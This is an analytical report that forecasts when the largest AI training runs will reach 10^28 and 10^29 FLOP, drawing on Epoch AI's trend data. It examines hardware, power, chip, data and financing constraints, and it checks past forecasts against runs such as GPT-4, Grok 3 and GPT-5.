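A standard way to reflect uncertainty in the inputs is to draw each one at random from its range, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times. Epoch AI did this for a related question, when training runs will reach the longest duration that makes economic sense. It drew a growth rate for training time from one set of bootstrap results and a maximum duration from another, then calculated when training time would reach that maximum. The median date was May 2027, with a 90% CI from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval extends further after the median than before it, partly because a decrease in the growth rate delays the date more than an equal increase brings it forward.

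For 10^28 FLOP, a pocket calculator gives nearly the same answer as a simulation. If Grok 4's compute is known to within a factor of three, with 90 percent confidence, the anchor contributes an error of 8.2 months either way. A growth rate between about 4x and 6x per year contributes about 2.8 months. When the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(8.2² + 2.8²) ≈ 8.7 months

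This puts the crossing between about September 2026 and February 2028. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the anchor, so knowing the growth rate more precisely would barely narrow the range. For 10^29 FLOP, the growth rate contributes about five months of error, and the combined error rises to 9.6 months.

By early December 2026, about 15 percent of the probability was on dates that had already passed. A forecaster who is confident that no model has yet crossed 10^28 FLOP can discard that part and rescale the rest, which moves the median from May 2027 to June 2027.

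The range is also too narrow because it assumes the record rises smoothly. In Epoch AI's table, more than 14 months went by before any model passed GPT-3, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record for about as long. Gaps like these mean a crossing could easily come several months early or late, even if the anchor and the growth rate were exactly right. A simulation can allow for this by adding a random delay based on past gaps between records, but it would still leave out the possibility that the trend itself changes.

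### Which event the date refers to

Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release, so a crossing date of May 2027 is a forecast of when the model will become public, after it has been trained. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses 100 days as the length of the largest training runs, based on models such as GPT-4 and Grok 3. If release comes three months after training ends, a model released in mid-May 2027 starts training in early November 2026 and finishes in mid-February 2027. A rule that applies from the start of training would therefore have to be ready about six months before the crossing date.

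These intervals vary. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, and Epoch AI listed it with a preliminary compute figure while it was still in training, so the recorded date came before the end of the run. A company can also finish a model without releasing it. 机器之心 describes charts published by Anthropic that include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by 5 December.

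The first model trained above a target may not be the first one known to the public. Epoch AI considers it likely that the largest models of any period will become publicly known, but its database cannot include a model that nobody has revealed. Epoch AI generally adds major models within two weeks of release, but only 38 percent of its records have a compute estimate, and a model without one cannot be identified as the first above the target. A later revision can also change which model is recorded as first.

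The end of training also has more than one meaning. A run that ends above the target crosses it earlier, so a run that will finish at 2 × 10^28 FLOP passes 10^28 at the halfway point if the hardware works at a steady pace. A model can also finish pretraining below the target and cross it during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's documentation is unclear on whether such a model would count, because its list of fields defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while its estimation guide records fine-tuning separately.

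To estimate when a given company will release its first model above the target, we need that company's own anchor and growth rate, and the result is much less certain. The largest OpenAI model in Epoch AI's table is GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. At 5x per year, OpenAI would release its first 10^28 model in July 2027. But Epoch AI's 90% CI for the growth of OpenAI's largest models was 3x to 10x per year, which gives a range from November 2026 to September 2028. This range doesn't account for any error in GPT-4.5's compute.

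Even the anchor is a guess for Anthropic. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov suggests that the company's next pretraining run, which it has delayed until January 2027, will probably take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, and if compute grows 5x per year, Anthropic's first 10^28 FLOP model would follow about 14 months after that run. The first model of that scale anywhere could arrive much earlier, because any developer could train it.

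### Working from the hardware

The alternative to extending the curve is to calculate how much compute a developer's hardware can supply:

training compute = hardware spending × speed per dollar × utilisation × duration

Epoch AI's 2025 projection of model counts works this way, and its starting values make a useful example. At the start of 2025, a leading training cluster cost about $3 billion. An H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking. Taking $34,000 as a middle value, the top speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s works out at 2.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. With 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds,

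C ≈ (3 × 10^9) × (2.9 × 10^10) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is close to the current estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which came out that February. But the inputs are rough. Epoch AI allows for utilisation of 20 to 60 percent, and the same $3 billion buys anywhere from 1.1 × 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the price and utilisation.

To get a date, the forecaster projects each input forward. In Epoch AI's median case, spending grows about 3x per year, speed per dollar 1.3x and duration 1.13x. Multiplied together before rounding, these rates give growth in training compute of about 4.6x per year, so the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP in about April 2027. This date agrees with the one from the curve because Epoch AI derived the 3x spending figure from the trend in training compute, after accounting for hardware and duration, instead of measuring spending growth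 directly. Multiplying the three rates returns the original trend, so the agreement does not independently confirm the date.

The hardware method adds information only when its inputs come from other sources, such as construction records or company budgets. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole site would need about 195 days to perform 10^28 FLOP, so a run started in early November 2026 would finish in the second half of May 2027. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could do the same work in 79 days.

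These are the earliest plausible dates for each site, because they assume that the developer uses every chip for a single run. Developers also need chips to serve customers and test ideas. Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies spend a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a long run. If only half of Colossus 2 were available, the run would take more than a year, and Epoch AI expects runs to stop making economic sense beyond about nine months.

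A calculation that starts from new chips also has to allow for the time it takes to put them to use. Across four generations of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI found that models were published an average of ten months after the chips they were trained on first became available. It therefore treats the H100, first available in September 2022, as if it had arrived in July 2023.

The hardware calculation works better than the trend for dates within about two years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that could host a record run in that period are already under construction, and outsiders can see many of them. The hardware calculation also works better for a single company whose sites are known, and when there is a specific reason to expect spending to depart from its trend. Epoch AI's scenarios for the first 10^28 model range from 2027 to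 2029, depending mainly on how much developers spend.

For later dates, the curve is usually safer, because the sites do not exist yet and small differences in the assumed growth of each input compound. Epoch AI's 2025 projection has speed per dollar growing 1.3x per year, while its November 2026 dashboard gives 1.49x since 2023 for the average dollar spent on AI chips. Over five years, that difference alone doubles the projected compute. The curve also reflects how developers have divided their chips between training and other work, which a forecaster working from the hardware has to guess.

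## What has to continue for the trend to hold until 2030?

If the largest training run keeps growing 5x per year from Grok 4, it will take about 7 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, nearly 1,400 times as much as Grok 4. At 4x per year, it will take 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP, or 500 times as much. Developers can reach this scale by using more chips, using faster ones, running them for longer, or wasting less of their capacity. Each of these has a limit, and the chips also require funding.

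### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI estimated how much each cause has contributed since 2018 among the running top 10 models. It fitted a separate trend to the number of chips in a run, the length of the run and the speed of each chip:

| Cause | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69x | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
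| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |

Because the rates multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The natural logarithms are 0.52, 0.43 and 0.34, which add up to 1.29, so the largest rate accounts for 40 percent of the growth. The three rates multiply to 3.6x per year, less than the 4.2x measured directly, because many models lack one or more of the three figures. Utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1x per year among the 22 models with an estimate, though the uncertainty range includes no growth.

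According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading clusters became 2.5x faster each year, with 1.6x as many chips and 1.6x the performance per chip. Training runs also became 1.53x longer each year, and utilisation rose 1.1x. Multiplying 2.5, 1.53 and 1.1 gives 4.2x a year, the same as the measured growth in training compute. About a third of that growth therefore came from longer runs, which required no new chips.

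The cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.5x per year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. This figure spreads the price of the chips over their working life and counts only the share each run uses. On that basis, the largest runs of 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and five more years at the same rate would multiply that by about 100, to tens of billions. Buying the whole cluster costs far more, and the report projects that the largest in 2030 will cost about $200 billion.

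### How long a run can usefully last

Chips and training methods keep improving, but a long training run is partly limited to the ones available when it began. A developer who starts later can use better ones and may finish a better model on the same day.

Suppose that a developer has fixed the release date and is deciding how many years earlier, L, to start. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, then starting L years earlier reduces what each day of training achieves by a factor of e^(−rL). The whole run achieves an amount proportional to

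L × e^(−rL)

which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, and that the speed a dollar buys grows 1.35x. So r = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% CI is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Growing budgets would shorten the limit further if a developer had to fix the number of chips at the start, but Epoch AI leaves this out because developers can add chips during a run.

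A run can go somewhat past this limit with little loss. By the same formula, a one-year run achieves only 6 percent less than an 8.6-month run, but a two-year run achieves less than half as much.

Since 2020, the length of frontier language-model training runs has grown about 1.4x per year. At that rate, runs would reach roughly nine months in 2027 (90% CI: 2025 to 2029). If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5x to about 3.6x per year (5 / 1.4). Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

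Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. "AI in 2030" cites recent reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If that is right, developers still have some room to lengthen them. Going from two months to 8.6 would yield 4.3 times the compute from the same chips, a one-time gain equal to about 11 months of growth at 5x per year.

### Power, chips, data and latency: the 2024 estimate

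Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examined whether it was technically possible for training compute to keep growing 4x per year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Chip numbers are in H100-equivalents.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
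| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | No supply figure; depends on delays in computation and communication | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

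Its power estimate starts from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, these chips needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but the estimate includes three expected changes: chips will do four times as much work per watt by 2030, developers will switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles efficiency again, and training will last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it rises only about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

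The study projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, leaving about 30 GW for AI. If the largest company has a third of this and can put 80 percent of its share into one run, both of which are guesses in the study, that run could use 8 GW, only 2 GW more than the 6 GW it would need. The low end of the study's range is 2 GW, which would support only 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a level the 5x curve from Grok 4 passes in October 2027.

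The study expected output of AI chips to grow 30 to 100 percent per year, limited mainly by how fast factories could expand production of high-speed memory and the packaging that joins it to the processors. Making the silicon was less of a constraint, because the H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5 percent of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer. In the study's median projection, one developer would have about 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

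Text could run out sooner, around 2029. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the study estimated that the indexed web held around 500 trillion, roughly 30 times more. Training a model 30 times larger on 30 times the data would take 900 times the compute by the 6ND formula, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Growing at 4x per year from 2024, training compute would reach that level in about five years. Images, audio and video add more data, and models can generate training data too.

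Newer reasoning models make generated data a more plausible source of training data. "AI in 2030" gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose training turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of generated tokens. The report forecasts that developers will use up public human-written text before 2030, possibly before 2027, but that this won't stop compute from growing. It is still uncertain how widely the benefits of generated data extend.

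Latency is the least restrictive limit. Training updates the parameters one batch of tokens at a time, and each update must finish before the next can begin. In the study's example, data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre need 110 milliseconds to exchange the results of each update. A 300-day run therefore has time for at most 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

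The study's conclusion supports 4x growth better than 5x. At 4x per year from Grok 4, the largest run reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in November 2029. At 5x, it gets there in March 2029 and is more than three times that size by the start of 2030. The study also covers only feasibility, not whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### Power and data centres in 2026

"AI in 2030" projects that the largest run will need about 10 GW by 2030, because the power for frontier runs has been growing 2.1x per year. This is more than the 6 GW in the 2024 study, even though the newer report expects a smaller run, of about 10^29 FLOP. The 2024 study assumed runs three times as long, which reduces the power needed by spreading the same work over more days. Without that assumption, its estimate would have been about 17 GW.

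Construction has gone faster than the 2024 study assumed. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. If half of those chips are in the United States, AI there already needs around 15 GW, compared with the 30 GW the study projected for 2030. Chip supply is also growing quickly. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, and the study assumed that one developer could get a fifth of world supply, so that supply would have to reach 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5x per year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

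Single sites are also large enough for the near term. By November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle could supply 1,037 MW to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the power needed for a record run grows 2.1x per year and reaches 10 GW in 2030, a record run in 2028 would need about 2.3 GW, almost exactly the full capacity of the Fairwater site.

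By 2030, a run on this trend would need the equivalent of four such sites linked together. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and the 2024 study found that the extra cabling would be cheap compared with the chips. Getting the power is harder. Transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete in the United States, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, which is why some developers generate power on site.

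The size of the largest site grows unevenly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site grew 3.3x per year from August 2024 to mid-2026, although simulated errors in the data gave rates from 2.3x to 5.1x. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several larger sites should bring the record back to its trend. Colossus 2 is large enough for a 10^28 FLOP run, so this pause need not delay the first run of that size. A run several times larger would have to use multiple sites or wait for a larger one.

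### Paying for the chips

"AI in 2030" describes investment as the largest uncertainty, but says it is likely to keep growing. The leading companies' revenue had been growing about 3x per year, and developers had already planned the clusters they would need until 2028.

So far, spending has kept up. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, and only a small part pays for the largest training runs.

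Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70 percent per year, while their cash from operations was growing only 23 percent. On those trends, spending overtakes cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing spending after that, the companies have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares.

Lenders have been willing to finance AI data centres. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and equipment when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's buildout and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, most of the loans depend on Google or the chip supplier Broadcom covering part of the losses if payments stop. Investors charged 8.5 percent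 interest on the $4.5 billion of equipment debt without such support, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest supported portion, which is also repaid first. A $200 billion cluster would require much more of this kind of lending.

Financial analysts expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to level off after 2027. Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If the AI portion of this spending levels off too, the computing capacity added each year will grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.3x to 1.5x a year. Developers could still train larger models for a while, because each year's chips add to those already installed.

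### Training compute is growing faster than chip capacity

The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows 5x per year and runs stop getting longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips must double each year.

"AI in 2030" estimates that a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way. If that share doubles every year, it reaches 5 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2028 and 80 percent in 2030. The 2024 study assumed that a single run could use at most about 26 percent of US AI capacity. If the same limit applies worldwide, the trend reaches it around the start of 2029, or about a year later if runs keep lengthening by 1.4x per year until 2027.

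A run's share of the world's compute can increase if the company acquires a larger part of that compute or puts more of its own compute into the run.

#### A larger share of world compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10 to 15 percent. With the AI laboratories within Google and Meta included, the total was probably still less than half. Other AI companies, recommendation systems and models for images or biology use much of the rest.

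OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is growth of about 4x per year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. The growth has continued, at least in spending. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

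At these rates, companies can keep increasing their share of world compute for only a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20 percent of world compute and grow 4x per year while the world total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches 80 percent in about five. If the world total grows only 2.5x per year, as recent chip sales suggest, they reach 80 percent in three. After that, they can grow no faster than the total. To keep their compute growing 4x per year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were dramatically speeding up economic growth.

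The share of world compute that matters for a single run is that of the company training it. If OpenAI's share rose from 12 percent to 33 percent, the 2024 study's guess for the largest company, it would have 2.75 times as much compute as it would at a constant share. That would cover the gap between 5x and 2.5x annual growth for about a year and a half.

#### A larger share of a company's own compute

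At any given time, a developer uses less than half of its chips to train its largest model. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs.

Training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 16 percent of what OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024 could have done in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. Raising that share to 50 percent would roughly triple the size of a run. If OpenAI's total compute grew only 2.5x per year, this increase would let training compute keep growing 5x per year for roughly 20 months.

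Using much more than half of a developer's compute for training would be inefficient. "AI in 2030" argues that developers do best when they spend similar amounts on training and on serving users, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer. Serving users also requires the same chips as training, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The compute used for experiments is also hard to cut.

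Together, the two kinds of room for growth would last about three years from the end of 2025, which is fairly close to the early 2029 date from the worldwide calculation. This estimate assumes that one company gets a third of the world's AI compute and uses half of that share for a single run, so it is closer to a maximum than a prediction.

### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI has also argued that growth in training compute will slow because larger projects have longer lead times, meaning more time passes between planning a project and deploying its model. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, since the returns are uncertain. They prefer to fund a smaller step, see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next. If each step takes longer than the last, investment grows more slowly.

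The lead time depends on what the developer has to buy or build:

| Main requirement | Company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
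| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time increases by four to five years, roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x per year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, which means the value of its compute would grow by an average of about 1.6x per year.

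The argument applies to a company's total compute and only indirectly to its largest run. Epoch AI says training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another one to two years if companies gave training a larger share of their compute. Its latest spending figures were from mid-2025, so that growth would end between the second half of 2026 and the second half of 2027.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main estimate in the same analysis is that each tenfold increase adds a year, but another part of it puts the figure at eight months, or possibly only four. Companies can shorten lead times, for instance by applying for permits before they have the funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors might learn to predict returns from a model's test results instead of waiting for it to go on sale. But the delay could be longer than estimated, because Epoch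 AI may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

Events since then suggest that the main estimate has been too pessimistic so far. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, compared with 2.2x growth in the calculation. The analysis projected Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it in 2028. However, under the argument, delays are greatest when companies need new chip factories, at investments of around $300 billion, and no single developer has reached that scale.

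### What a slowdown does to a crossing date

A slowdown affects only the growth that is still to come when it starts. If growth falls from g to h when the largest run has reached B FLOP, the crossing date for a larger target T moves back by

ln(T / B) × (1 / ln(h) − 1 / ln(g)) years.

Suppose that the largest run follows the 5x curve from Grok 4 until it reaches 10^28 FLOP in May 2027, and that growth then changes. The dates for 10^29 FLOP are:

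| Growth after May 2027 | What would cause it | 10^29 FLOP | Largest run at the start of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | The trend continues | October 2028 | 7 × 10^29 |
| 3.6x | Runs stop getting longer | March 2029 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 2.5x | The largest run grows only as fast as chip capacity | November 2029 | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| 2x | Lead times hold spending growth to 1.6x | September 2030 | 6 × 10^28 |
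| 1.4x | Only the price of computing improves | March 2034 | 2.4 × 10^28 |

The 2x row multiplies the 1.6x growth in spending by 1.3x for cheaper computing. The last row is a pessimistic case in which the compute available for the largest run grows only as fast as computing speed per dollar. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online forum post, is only slightly less pessimistic. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, which means about 1.5x to 1.7x per year when applied to the logarithm of a 5x rate.

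The dates depend on when growth slows as well as by how much. If companies can keep increasing the share of chips in their largest runs until January 2029, and growth then falls to 2.5x a year, the date for 10^29 FLOP does not change, but the date for 10^30 FLOP moves from March 2030 to March 2031. If instead runs stopped lengthening around the time of Grok 4, and growth has been 3.6x a year since, the date for 10^28 FLOP moves from May to November 2027, and the date for 10^29 FLOP moves to August 2029.

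## How well has the trend predicted the largest training runs so far?

An early and influential trend in training compute stopped holding within about two years of its publication. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez found that compute for the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. By their estimate, AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network.

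Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet took 0.0058 of these, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 65 months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Extending the trend over that time gives

(1.5 × 10^23) × 2^(65 / 3.4) ≈ 8.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some 4,000 times less than the 2018 trend predicted. That trend implied that a run of GPT-4's size would happen in October 2019. Its prediction was already nearly 300 times too high when GPT-3 came out in May 2020.

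AlphaGo Zero explains only part of why OpenAI's trend predicted too much compute, even though Epoch AI's later estimate for that model is more than 200 times lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's data also included Neural Architecture Search, a Google system from late 2016 that designed networks automatically and used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days. From AlexNet to that system, compute doubled about every four months. Extending this slower rate from AlexNet to March 2023 still gives around 10^27 FLOP, roughly 50 times GPT-4's total.

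The trend could not last because it depended on training starting out cheap. In 2018, OpenAI believed the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars. If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35x per year, growing compute 11.5x per year requires hardware spending to grow 8.5x per year. At that rate, a $5 million cluster in May 2018 would have become a $140 billion cluster by March 2023, or about $20 billion if runs had also become 1.5x longer each year. Even at the start of 2025, a leading cluster cost about $3 billion.

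Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend might continue for several more years, but they made no forecast for 2023. They named cost as an eventual limit and warned that nobody could tell from past growth how long the trend would last.

### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Epoch AI's slower trend has done much better. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) and calculated how large the biggest models would have been when GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out if training compute had grown 4x or 5x per year. The study also gives the growth rates that a forecaster would have found using only models from before GPT-3. The last two rows below apply those rates in the same way.

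| Growth per year | Data used for the rate | March 2023 (GPT-4: 2 × 10^25) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra: 5 × 10^25) | Date for 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Up to May 2024 | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | January 2024 |
| 5x | Up to May 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | July 2023 |
| 3.2x | All notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | October 2024 |
| 6.9x | Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | January 2023 |

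At growth rates of 4x and 5x per year, the predictions are within a factor of about two of both estimates, and the predicted date for a model of Gemini Ultra's size is off by at most five months. But this is a weak test, because the data used to estimate those rates included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It shows that growth was fairly steady after GPT-3, but it doesn't show that anyone could have picked the right rate in 2020.

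The last two rows are a fairer test. Epoch AI describes their predictions as reasonably consistent with what happened, and the true values fall between them. However, the two predictions for December 2023 differ by a factor of 15, and of the two predicted dates for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, one is 10 months late and the other is 11 months early.

Epoch AI's 2022 study found that compute for the very largest models was growing only 2.3x per year. This rate seems the most relevant to the largest training runs, yet it predicted GPT-4's timing worse than the study's rate for ordinary models. Starting from GPT-3, it puts a model with GPT-4's training compute in June 2025, more than two years late. The rate for ordinary models, a doubling about every six months, gives a date only three months late.

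### The first model above 10^26 FLOP

The first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI had already published its growth range of 4x to 5x a year by then, so this crossing tests the trend on new data. Epoch AI later revised its compute estimate for Grok 3, but both estimates are well above 10^26 FLOP.

| Target (FLOP) | From GPT-3 at 4x | From GPT-3 at 5x | From GPT-4 at 4x | From GPT-4 at 5x | First known model |
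|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | November 2022 | July 2022 | – | – | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| 10^26 | July 2024 | December 2023 | April 2024 | March 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| 10^27 | March 2026 | June 2025 | December 2025 | August 2025 | None listed by September 2026 |

Every predicted date is too early, by about 7 to 14 months for 10^26 FLOP. But the trend's range for Grok 3's training compute contains the current estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Extending the curve from GPT-4 to February 2025 gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 4x growth per year and 4.7 × 10^26 at 5x.

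The forecast can get the size right and the date wrong because the record for training compute rises in jumps. A curve that starts from a new record starts at the top of a jump, so it rises while the actual record stays flat. The next record then usually passes the target by a wide margin. Grok 3 used 3.5 times the compute needed to cross 10^26 FLOP. At 5x per year, that is nine months of growth, which accounts for most of the 11-month error in the forecast that starts from GPT-4.

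A forecaster can partly correct for this by adding a delay to any date calculated from a new record. Adding six months would have improved all six predictions for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Two crossings are too few to determine the right delay, but there is good reason to expect dates calculated from a new record to be too early.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI also released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, is quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold increase in compute and had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one was large enough. Epoch AI's current estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is also ten times its estimate for GPT-4. The two releases were almost two years apart, so the training compute of OpenAI's largest model grew only about 3.2x per year.

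GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and by Transformer's calculation, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. The 5x-per-year curve from GPT-4 also reaches 10^27 FLOP in August 2025.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning models. Post-training, the stages after pretraining, typically used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining until new reinforcement-learning methods made it far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training with the new methods lets a model that cost $20 million to pretrain match one that cost $200 million. The tenfold saving is rough and varies between benchmarks.

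OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But generating answers for reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and the training also takes many experiments and carefully prepared problems. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time for this because competitors were gaining on it, with Anthropic's models consistently better at coding.

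Chips were also in short supply. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst interviewed by Transformer, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more, using about half of the company's chips for three months. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the whole project probably used more compute.

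Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and at that pace it goes from 1 percent to 100 percent of pretraining compute in eight months. After that, any further increase in post-training compute requires much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the chart it published in November 2026 gives their pretraining loss (prediction error after pretraining), not their compute, so it doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

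### The record after Grok 4

Grok 4 set the current training-compute record of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Transformer reports that it was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger pretraining run. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs grew 5x per year over the same period.

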